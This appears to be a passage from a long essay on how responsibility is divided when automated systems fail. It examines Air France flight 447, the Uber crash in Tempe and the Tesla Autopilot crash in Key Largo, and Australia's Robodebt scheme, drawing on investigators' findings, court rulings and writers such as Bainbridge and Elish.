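The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the crew's predicament 26 years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants. She argued that designers see the human operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks that nobody has worked out how to automate, including taking over when the automation cannot cope. Something is usually wrong by then, so the operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than before.

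Automation makes both unlikely. Manual skill fades without use, especially the sense of how far to move a control and when. Bainbridge warned that an operator who has lost this sense may overcorrect and make the process oscillate. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people seldom use it. Someone who has only been monitoring a system understands its current state less well than someone who has been controlling it, and needs time to catch up. She noted that operators in some plants came in at least 15 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. The captain of flight 447 did not have that time, because the aircraft was already falling when he entered the cockpit.

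People are bad at monitoring, because their attention flags within about half an hour if almost nothing happens. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first generation of automated plants depended on operators who had learned their skills by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. Simulators help, but they can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated. Her last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely get to practise.

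Much of this fits flight 447. In the six months before the accident, the younger copilot had flown 368 hours, with 16 landings and 18 take-offs. His colleague had flown 204 hours, with nine landings. Neither had trained in flying by hand at high altitude. They had practised approaching a stall in a simulator, but at low altitude and knowing the warning was coming. Both had also done an exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous six months, but it produced no failure messages, whereas the real event produced many. When the younger copilot first corrected the roll, he moved the stick almost from one end of its travel to the other, though the BEA puts this down partly to the aircraft's unfamiliar response in alternate law.

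Bainbridge's argument explains why almost any crew would have been at its weakest in that minute, and so more likely to lose control, but not why this crew lost control when others, who also had almost no practice flying by hand at cruising altitude, did not.

### How far the pilots were to blame

Elish describes the pilots as a moral crumple zone because they absorbed the blame for a system they only partly controlled. American news reports led with the pilots' loss of "cognitive control", a phrase from the BEA's conclusions. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus had known of the icing problem and was beginning to replace the probes. Elish contrasts this coverage with a 1986 article about the Airbus A320, in which an aviation expert promised that the computers would protect the aircraft from a pilot's "dumb moves". She argues that the industry presented automation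 as safer than people, yet relied on people to take over at the worst moment.

She traces part of the problem to certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. Since no certificate covers the autopilot and the pilot together, a failed handover can only count as a human failure. American regulations also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computers do.

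Elish grants that the pilots had the knowledge and the time to recover from what she calls a "relatively simple problem". There is a stronger case against them. They recognised within seconds that the speed readings were gone. The older copilot pointed out the climb, and the younger one agreed to descend but did not. Both sat through almost a minute of stall warnings while the aircraft shook in a way that an A330 does only near a stall. Of the six events that the BEA lists as leading to the accident, the first is the faulty speed readings and the other five are things the crew did or failed to do.

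Yet some of those failings were common. When the BEA studied earlier losses of airspeed in cruise, it found that no crew had carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed, and that almost all who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. In both respects the crew of flight 447 acted as the system had led other pilots to act, so it makes little sense to treat this as a personal lapse. The long pull on the stick is different, because no crew in the earlier cases did anything similar.

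Elish's term therefore fits only in part, since these pilots had more direct control of the aircraft after the disconnection than before it. They lacked practice and a clear picture of what was happening, which is a good reason to blame them less, but their actions still mattered as a cause.

### A known danger

Airbus, Air France and the authorities had known for some time that ice crystals could block the probes, and had exchanged a good deal of technical information about the problem. Airbus and Air France had decided to switch to a newer probe model, and Air France modified its first aircraft on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash. EASA, the European aviation regulator, had examined the incidents and decided not to make the change compulsory.

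According to the BEA, all three organisations considered the risk under control because a procedure existed for crews who lost their airspeed. Crews had repeatedly failed to apply it, but because nothing terrible had followed, nobody concluded that the procedure was not working as a safeguard. The BEA gives this failure to learn from earlier flights as the first factor in its explanation of the accident. The three organisations had relied on pilots as the last safeguard without making sure that pilots could fill that role.

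The search for the aircraft is a plainer example of people waiting for one another. The Brazilian controller assumed that his colleague in Dakar, Senegal, would call if flight 447 did not turn up. The controller in Dakar was waiting to hear from the next centre, on the island of Sal in Cape Verde. The first formal alert came from Madrid, about six hours after the crash, and the first search aircraft took off almost three hours after that. The delay caused no deaths, because nobody could have survived the impact.

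### Seventeen years in the courts

In France, investigating judges gather the evidence in serious criminal cases and decide whether to send them to trial. On 29 August 2019, the judges in Paris dismissed the case against Airbus and Air France. The Paris Court of Appeal's investigating chamber overruled them in May 2021 and sent both companies to trial for involuntary manslaughter. The court's summary gives both dates (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026).

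The trial court acquitted both companies on 17 April 2023. It found that they had made errors of "imprudence" but saw "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident, as Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports. That standard is hard to meet in a case like this, because a warning or a training course could have saved the aircraft only if the pilots acted on it, and nobody can be certain how these two would have reacted.

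Prosecutors appealed ten days later. After a hearing that lasted from September to November 2025, the Paris appeal court (Cour d'appel de Paris) convicted both companies on 21 May 2026. It fined each 225,000 euros, the maximum, and ordered them to pay the costs of the proceedings. The court's findings, *Les fautes retenues* (2026), list four negligent faults by Airbus and two by Air France.

| Company | Fault | What the court thought proper care would have changed |
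|---|---|---|
| Airbus | Provided no message explaining the origin of the failure | A general message in the first seconds would have enabled the crew to react properly |
| Airbus | Had not introduced its "Stall Recovery" procedure before the accident | The crew could have responded correctly while the aircraft was still recoverable |
| Airbus | Rated the loss of airspeed "major" when it should have been "hazardous" | EASA could have ordered changes to procedures and training, and the aircraft could not have kept flying as before |
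| Airbus | Kept silent or delayed when it should have informed airlines | Airlines could have warned and trained their crews in time |
| Air France | Gave its pilots no training, or unsuitable training, for this situation | The crew would have been able to deal with it |
| Air France | Took too little account of its own crews' icing incidents in 2008 and 2009 | Pilots would have had the information they needed |

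On each point the court held that the fault had contributed in an "indirect but certain" way to the situation that made the deaths possible. Whether the faults contributed is easier to answer with confidence than whether better-prepared pilots would have saved the aircraft. It is hard to deny that the companies helped put an unprepared crew in front of an unexplained failure. The court went further than the BEA on one technical point, relying on experts who thought the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet, roughly its height when the captain returned. If they were right, a clear recovery procedure would have helped more, and the silent warning did more harm, than the BEA's account suggests.

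The defence had argued that the pilots' faults alone caused the accident and broke the chain of causation leading back to the companies. The court rejected this argument and held the two companies "solely and entirely responsible for the crash", as quoted in AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). The French pilots' union SNPL welcomed the ruling in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026) as an essential step in recognising who was responsible.

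"Solely" is hard to reconcile with the BEA's findings if it is meant to describe what caused the crash. The companies deserve blame for the six faults, which also make the pilots' mistakes easier to understand, but none of the faults forced the younger copilot to keep pulling back after his colleague had told him to descend. "Solely" also leaves out the regulator, EASA, which was not a defendant. The court held that Airbus's rating had kept EASA from acting, but EASA had looked at the icing incidents itself and chosen not to require new probes.

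The convictions may not be final. Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, which reviews the law but does not retry the facts. In *AF447 Flight* (2026), a statement issued on the day of the verdict, Airbus objected that the ruling contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the acquittal and the prosecutors' submissions at the first trial.

### The four questions

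The probes stopped working, so in the everyday sense a component failed. But the BEA found that they met requirements stricter than the certification standards, and that those standards did not reflect conditions at high altitude, with most of the reported incidents occurring outside the range the standards covered. The autopilot, the control laws and the stall warning all worked as designed. Better probes would still have prevented the accident, so this is a weaker example than Überlingen of harm without a faulty part.

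At the decisive moment, the younger copilot had the duty and the means to fly the aircraft, but poor information. The older copilot had noticed the climb and could have taken over sooner. The captain had left the cockpit without formally naming the younger, less experienced copilot as his deputy, and the older one gradually took the lead without taking command. The BEA doubted that a better handover would have changed what followed. Responsibility in the cockpit was unclear, but it was less divided than it had been between the controller and the two crews in the Überlingen collision.

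Divided responsibility helped cause the crash, mainly in the years before it, when the manufacturer, the airline and the regulator each relied on a procedure that crews were not using. But the appeal court also identified specific decisions and failures by the two companies. Airbus chose a rating and was slow to pass on what it knew, and Air France did too little with reports from its own pilots. Calling all of this diffusion would obscure who made those decisions.

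The BEA explained the accident in detail within about a year of recovering the recorders. Air France paid families 17,500 euros per victim in 2009, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). The two companies' combined criminal penalty came almost 17 years after the crash and amounts to about 2,000 euros per victim. No individual manager or official was convicted. For most of those 17 years, the pilots, who died in the crash, were the only people whose conduct the public could connect to the accident.

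## Drivers who supervise automated cars: the crashes in Tempe and Key Largo

The pilots of flight 447 knew they had to fly when the autopilot disconnected, but people who supervise an automated car often have to notice for themselves that something is about to go wrong. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the driver's seat, had been looking down. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was reaching for a dropped phone when his Tesla Model S ran through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

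Both drivers neglected their duty to watch the road. In the Tempe crash, Vasquez was the only person a court punished. In the Key Largo crash, a jury also assigned the carmaker a percentage of the responsibility.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

The fullest account of the Tempe crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car was a Volvo XC90 Uber had fitted with its own driving software, radar, cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. It drove itself along routes Uber had mapped. The operator had to watch the road with hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, ready to take over.

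The software sorted detected objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other". It predicted an object's path from the usual goal of its class and the object's earlier positions. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along the lane. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It treated "other" objects as stationary. It did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It could predict that they would cross only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

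| Seconds before impact | Classification and predicted path | Car and operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Radar detects Herzberg; the car is doing 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other, stationary | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, moving along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, stationary | |
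| 2.5 | Bicycle, moving along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Other, stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Steering around is no longer possible; a one-second delay before any braking begins |
| About 1 | | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | | The delay ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | Vasquez turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

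She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Uber called the delay "action suppression". It applied when avoiding a collision would require braking harder or more suddenly than the software's normal limits allowed. The software delayed braking for one second to check whether the danger was real and give the operator time to take control. Uber wanted to prevent violent braking for false alarms, but the car did not alert the operator when the second began. Afterward, the software would brake to its limit only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

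By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, a car that started to brake 1.2 seconds before impact would have stopped, or nearly stopped, in time if it had braked as hard as police found possible on that road. Within Uber's braking limits, it would still have hit Herzberg at around 30 mph or more, even without the delay. The late recognition and the weak braking therefore did more harm than the delay alone.

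### Safeguards that Uber had removed

The Volvo came from the factory with collision warning and automatic braking that could detect pedestrians, but both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. Its automatic braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance, but a British track test with a dummy and a bicycle also ended in a miss or a much slower impact. By December 2018, nine months after the crash, Uber had changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should have priority.

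In the autumn of 2017 Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Previously, one operator watched the road and the other recorded what the software did. Uber installed a tablet that made recording easier and assigned both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB found that this change gave the driver more to do and removed a second person who might have spotted a hazard or reminded the driver to watch the road.

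Vasquez could probably have prevented the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start reacting. While the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but the tablet's data did not support this.

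The board called her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop monitoring a system that seldom fails. Bainbridge had described the same tendency in industrial operators. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. Uber had reason to expect distraction, because it had caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Every car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings unless someone had reported a violation, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's.

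Uber trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that stepped into the road away from crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians who did this in Tempe. Uber therefore knew about the hazard, but its software had no provision for it, and the company left operators to deal with it.

### What the board found

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Contributing factors included Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which the board attributed to an "inadequate safety culture". Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no experience in safety management. The board also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk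 while impaired by methamphetamine. She had crossed from a median where signs forbade crossing but decorative brickwork looked like a path. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

The last contributing factor was Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. American law leaves vehicle safety to a federal agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and drivers' conduct to the states. A car that a computer drives and a person supervises does not fit this division well. NHTSA invited developers to submit a safety assessment but did not require one or evaluate those it received. By late 2019 it had received 16 assessments, while 62 developers held testing permits in California alone. Arizona asked for a written statement only from companies testing cars with nobody inside. Uber's car had Vasquez in it, so the company filed nothing.

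### Who answered for Herzberg's death

Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme soon after the crash (Fortune, 2019). The decision whether to prosecute went to another county's chief prosecutor, Sheila Polk, because the local office had previously worked with Uber. In a letter, Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether she thought the company had committed no crime or that she could not prove one.

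Polk returned the case to the local office and advised it to have an expert analyse the crash video, which she thought probably misrepresented what a driver could have seen. In the video, Herzberg emerges from the dark only about two seconds before impact. In a police test under the same lighting, an officer who drove the car slowly saw a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet away. That result weakened what might have been Vasquez's best defence, that nobody could have seen Herzberg in time.

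Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers said she had been reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. They also argued that, with one operator per car, such a crash was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only".

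Vasquez is a less sympathetic example of a moral crumple zone than the pilots of flight 447. She had working brakes, a clear view and a specific duty to watch the road. But Uber's decisions were also deliberate, and the people who made them had more time to think than she did. The criminal case dealt with her glances away from the road and did not address those decisions.

### The Key Largo jury

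McGee was driving his own car, with no employer to train or monitor him. Tesla's Autopilot kept the car in its lane and at a set distance from traffic, but it was a "Level 2" system, which requires the driver to watch the road constantly. McGee was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode part of Autopilot's control. The car went past a stop sign at about 62 mph.

Benavides's family and Angulo settled with McGee and took Tesla to federal court in Miami. They argued that Tesla should have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on roads it had not designed the system for, and done more to check that they were paying attention. They also said the name "Autopilot" suggested more than the system could do. Tesla blamed McGee. Before the trial, the court had rejected most of that argument and held that a reasonable jury could find the design defective, according to Marquette University Law School's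 *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the harm to the victims at $129 million, and Tesla owed only its own share:

$129 million × 0.33 = $42.57 million

Of this, $19.5 million went to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. McGee's share was $86.43 million, but he was not a defendant, so the verdict did not require him to pay it. The plaintiffs could not collect it from Tesla either.

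The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. The 67:33 split did not reduce this sum, so Tesla owed about $243 million in total. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* connects the punitive award with trial evidence about earlier crashes, Tesla's exaggeration of what Autopilot could do, and suggestions that the company had deleted crash data. Tesla had reportedly turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

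Tesla asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to set the verdict aside. She refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). She also found no legal error (Gairola, *Elon Musk's Tesla Must Pay $243 Milllion In 2019 Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Florida normally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. Bloom applied the cap to the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which allowed up to $387 million in punitive damages.

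### Should a maker answer for a reckless driver?

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. It mainly argues that a manufacturer should not have to pay for what a reckless driver did. Business groups developed this argument in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that McGee was steering and accelerating himself, that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that everyone knows the danger of speeding past a stop sign while looking for a phone. Features such as automatic braking for objects outside the lane would also have brought their own risks, since a car that brakes for an obstacle that isn't there may be hit from behind. In their view, the verdict punishes Tesla for offering any driver assistance, because a Model S without Autopilot would not have needed the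 extra features.

According to the brief, the plaintiffs argue that a company that supplies Autopilot must also guard against the risky behaviour of some users. This seems the better view in principle. A system that takes over steering and speed makes it easier to look away, so it is consistent to ask for attention checks in cars that have such a system and not in cars that lack one. The legal test is also broader than the brief's summary suggests. The groups write of consumers using a product "as intended", but the Florida rule they quote earlier adds "or in a reasonably foreseeable manner".

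The danger was foreseeable by 2019. After a driver using Autopilot died in Florida in 2016, the NTSB recommended that six makers of such systems find better ways to sense whether drivers were paying attention. It is harder to show that the missing features would have saved Benavides. If Tesla had blocked Autopilot on that road, McGee might have watched where he was going, or he might have reached for the phone anyway.

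The case for punishing Tesla is weaker than the case for making it compensate the victims. The plaintiffs sued under strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. Punitive damages in Florida require clear evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group, argues that Tesla's conduct could not have been either, because the company followed industry standards and tried to reduce misuse, and the driver bore most of the fault. In *Tesla v. Banner*, a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash in 2025, partly because Tesla had complied with industry standards and warned drivers. That precedent is a serious obstacle for the plaintiffs, but compliance is weak evidence of care because the NTSB found in late 2019 that NHTSA had no required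 safety standards for automatic braking or automated driving.

Tesla's supporters also say that Bloom should have applied the cap to Tesla's share of the compensation. Their arguments would lead to very different sums:

| If the appeals court | Compensation from Tesla | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upholds the judgment | $42.57 million | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Caps punishment at three times Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
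| Limits punishment to the same amount as Tesla's share, on constitutional grounds | $42.57 million | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| Rejects punitive damages | $42.57 million | None | $42.57 million |
| Finds Tesla not liable | None | None | None |

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least apply the lower cap, according to the Chinese news site iFeng (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and its latest entry is the groups' brief of 9 July 2026.

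### What a percentage settles

Dividing fault by percentage solves part of the problem of many hands. The Key Largo jury could hold McGee mainly responsible and still make Tesla pay. A criminal court has to find a defendant guilty or not guilty, and Arizona prosecutors never charged Uber. The Key Largo trial also let jurors see internal Tesla evidence, which Electrek, a news site that covers electric cars, considers more important than the amount awarded.

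The percentages are an odd measure of blame, though, because they have to add up to 100. If the jury had also had to assign a share to NHTSA for setting no standards, McGee's or Tesla's share would have shrunk, even though neither had behaved any better. Moral blame isn't divided this way, since two people who could each have prevented a death may both be fully to blame for it.

The 33% share also applies to Tesla as a single party. It leaves open who decided to let drivers use Autopilot on such roads, and what that person should have done instead. Thompson's method of asking what each official contributed would have to begin with those questions. Under the British Automated Vehicles Act, by contrast, a responsible company is named in advance.

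Even the amount of compensation depends on who is hurt. According to Marquette University Law School, most people killed in Autopilot crashes were the drivers. In most American states, a driver who bears 67% of the fault receives no compensation. If McGee had been the victim, Tesla would usually have owed him no compensation under the same jury findings.

The dispute over the cap raises a similar problem. If the cap on punitive damages depends on the maker's share of fault, a more careless driver lowers the maximum penalty, even when the complaint is that the maker failed to guard against careless drivers. Bloom's method avoids this but has its own absurd result, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce points out: a company with 1% of the fault for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation and up to $3 million in punitive damages. Percentages of fault mostly determine how much each party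 pays. They get some money to victims and give companies a reason to be careful, but they explain little about what each party should have done.

### The four questions

Neither crash is a clear case of component failure. In Tempe, the NTSB found no fault in the Volvo's mechanical systems, and Uber's software reported no failures on the trip. The software did misclassify Herzberg, but it was unfinished and its developers expected such errors, and the report cites no specification for how often it had to be right. The rules for discarding earlier positions and delaying the brakes worked as Uber had designed them. In Key Largo, the plaintiffs alleged a design defect, which in law can exist even if every part works as its maker intended.

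Just before the Tempe crash, Vasquez had the duty and the means to intervene, and she could have seen Herzberg by looking up. The software had been tracking Herzberg for over four seconds but did not alert Vasquez until it was too late. McGee had even more direct control because his foot was on the accelerator. Responsibility on the road was therefore fairly concentrated in both cases, especially in Key Largo.

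Divided responsibility helped cause the Tempe crash. Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies, the operator relied on the software to drive, and state and federal authorities relied largely on the company to ensure safety. Yet Uber made the car more dangerous by reducing the number of people in it from two to one, which counts against a simple rule that involving more people makes a system less safe. The evidence is weaker for Key Largo because a driver can look for a phone in any car, although the jury accepted that Autopilot's design contributed to the crash.

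After Herzberg's death, Uber paid her family and Vasquez received probation. The NTSB publicly explained the crash, but no manager or official faced a penalty, and by November 2019 Arizona still had not changed its testing rules. McGee settled over the Key Largo crash, and the appeals court may still reduce or overturn the judgment against Tesla. If the judgment stands, Tesla will have paid damages for its design, but no individual at the company will have been held accountable.

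## Robodebt: automated welfare debts in Australia

Under Robodebt, a scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, the Australian government searched for welfare recipients who seemed to have under-reported their earnings and told them to pay money back. Many owed nothing, and the way the government calculated the debts was unlawful. In the Tempe and Key Largo crashes, a driver at the controls could have stopped the car, but Robodebt removed most of the staff who had checked the computer's calculations before they affected people.

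The software was simple automation that compared two government records, divided one number by another and sent letters, all according to rules officials had written. Matthias's argument about unpredictable machines doesn't apply, because the software did not learn from examples and anyone who knew the rules could work out what it would do.

The main source is the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the commission's overview, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) summarises the findings by chapter.

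### How averaging creates a debt

Australian law ties income support to what a person earns in each fortnight, so that help arrives when earnings are low. The tax office knew only what an employer had paid someone over a longer period, often a whole financial year. Robodebt spread that total evenly over the fortnights in the period, a method called income averaging. If the average was higher than the income a person had declared while on benefits, the system treated the difference as undeclared income.

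Suppose a woman earns 26,000 Australian dollars in a full-time job from July to December. In January she becomes a student, claims a benefit and correctly reports that she earns nothing. In this simplified example, the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100.

| Per fortnight | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
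| Actual income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Income the system assumes | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she receives | None | $500 |
| Benefit due on the assumed income | None claimed | $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50 |

The system calculates that she received $450 too much in each of 13 fortnights, a total of $5,850. The scheme's 10% penalty raises the bill to $6,435, although she owes nothing.

Deanna Amato, whose court case helped end the scheme, had worked full-time for half the year and then studied. Irregular income like hers was common. Peter Whiteford, who analysed benefit records for the Royal Commission, reports on Austaxpolicy that only about 5% of people with earnings on the main unemployment benefit, and less than 3% of those on youth payments, had a stable income through the year. In 2014, Human Services, the department that ran the scheme, had found that just over 95% of the debts it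 calculated by averaging differed from the amounts its staff worked out by hand. That figure does not measure the size of the errors, some of which favoured the recipient.

### Who had to prove the debt

Human Services had compared its records with tax data for years. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) reports that the comparison produced about 300,000 mismatches a year and that staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most serious. Staff treated a mismatch as a reason to look for evidence of a debt. An officer read the file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't settle the matter, the officer could use legal powers to get pay records from the employer.

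Under Robodebt, the department treated the mismatch itself as evidence of a debt. It planned about 783,000 reviews for 2016–17, and could do that many only by leaving the investigation to recipients. A letter told them to explain the mismatch on a website. If they didn't, the computer averaged their income and raised a debt. A department that claims money would normally have to show that someone owes it, but now recipients had to show that they didn't. They had to do this for work done up to five years earlier, although the department's website had advised people to keep payslips for six months.

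Human Services knew that many people would not reply to the letters, because about 60% of recipients in its 2015 pilots had made no contact. Some had moved house since they last claimed a benefit. Other recipients logged on and correctly confirmed their yearly total, without any warning that the system would then average it. Officials had left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online. By 27 January 2017 the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those whose cases it had processed.

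The department could deduct the debt from current benefits, take tax refunds or send debt collectors. Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse, told reporters that the department took $11,500 from her bank account in 2017 although she had agreed to a payment plan (Canberra Daily, *Revealed*, 2026). The Royal Commission knew of several people who had died by suicide after the scheme raised debts against them. By July 2017 Alan Tudge, the minister for Human Services, knew of two such deaths in which the family had named the scheme as a factor.

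In 2020 the government agreed to repay $746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of about $1,960 each, and wrote off another $1.751 billion in debts. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, issued under a later government, refers to "more than 500,000 victims". The larger number presumably includes people who had not yet paid anything.

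Automation allowed the scheme to reach so many people, but averaging did not depend on it. From July 2015, before the website existed, staff applied the same approach by hand to about 100,000 mismatches. In 2017, after public protests, Tudge restored a manual step before any averaging. The debts remained unlawful because staff applied the same rule as the computer. Human oversight could have helped only if reviewers had been free to reject the average as evidence.

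### Where the legal warnings went

Human Services paid benefits and collected debts. A second department, Social Services, was responsible for welfare policy and knew the legislation best. For five years, one or both departments received warnings that averaging was unlawful.

| Date | Warning | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at Social Services advise that averaging may not be consistent with the law | Human Services carries on developing the proposal |
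| February 2015 | A brief tells Scott Morrison, the minister for Social Services, that the law would have to change | He tells the departments to work on it, but the change never comes |
| January 2017 | The acting head of Human Services asks for legal advice | The department stops work on the request |
| 2017 onwards | Members of an appeals tribunal cancel debts because an average cannot prove one | Human Services corrects those cases and keeps averaging |
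| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz says in a draft that averaging is not permissible | Social Services never asks for a final version |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors see no legal basis for a debt that a recipient is challenging in court | Human Services recalculates her debt to zero, but seeks a further opinion |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averages alone cannot establish a debt | The government concedes Amato's case and ends the practice in November |

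Two of these handovers mattered most. In January 2015 Social Services sent its objections to Human Services. Mark Withnell, the manager there who oversaw checks on payments, passed them to two colleagues with the words "DO NOT FORWARD". He then removed every mention of averaging and of new legislation from the draft brief. Social Services got the legal warning put back, but the brief Morrison signed did not make it obvious that averaging was the reason for it. A few weeks later the proposal went to a Cabinet committee in a paper that left out the warning, did not mention averaging, and promised "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated".

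Officials at Social Services, including Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, saw that paper before it went to Cabinet. Wilson said she had believed that averaging was no longer part of the plan. The Royal Commission accepted this but concluded that she had avoided asking how the scheme could work without averaging, because Human Services was resisting her department's advice and the minister wanted the proposal to go ahead.

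The other handover came in early 2017, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began to examine the scheme. Social Services gave his office new in-house legal advice, which allowed averaging "as a last resort" and cited no statute or court case in support. The Ombudsman's staff pressed for any earlier advice. The department then sent the 2014 advice and said Human Services had since resolved the legal problem by changing the process so that people could correct the tax data, though the proposal had included that step from the beginning.

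Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, accepted this. In his report, he criticised the letters, the website and the lack of help for vulnerable people, but he called the debts "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS" (the Department of Human Services). That is a weak test of accuracy, because the department had stopped asking employers for information. He was also reassured that about 20% of reviews ended without a debt, as under the old system. This shows little about accuracy, because the other 80% included people whose debts were based on averages.

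Glenn's office had drafted a passage on whether the scheme was legal, but he left it out of the report. The Royal Commission concluded that his investigation "did more harm than good" (*Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, The Canberra Times). For the next two years, ministers and officials answered critics by citing the Ombudsman's report, which was based on what their own departments had told him.

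### An accountability sink?

Dan Davies, a former Bank of England economist, calls procedures that frustrate complaints in this way "accountability sinks". In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), he defines them as processes that produce decisions for which nobody has to answer. For example, a gate attendant who turns a passenger away from an overbooked flight did not make the rule and cannot change it. The managers who could change it never meet the passenger, so the complaint has no effect. Such processes can be useful, since a clerk who can't waive a rule can't sell exemptions from it.

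For recipients, Robodebt fits the description well. The letters directed them to a website, and telephone staff had instructions to do the same. The debt notices did not explain the calculation. The appeals tribunal is an even better example. Its members cancelled individual debts for a reason that applied to every averaged debt. Human Services could have appealed to settle the point, but it accepted each decision for that case alone and ignored the reason. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so the next person with the same complaint had to begin again.

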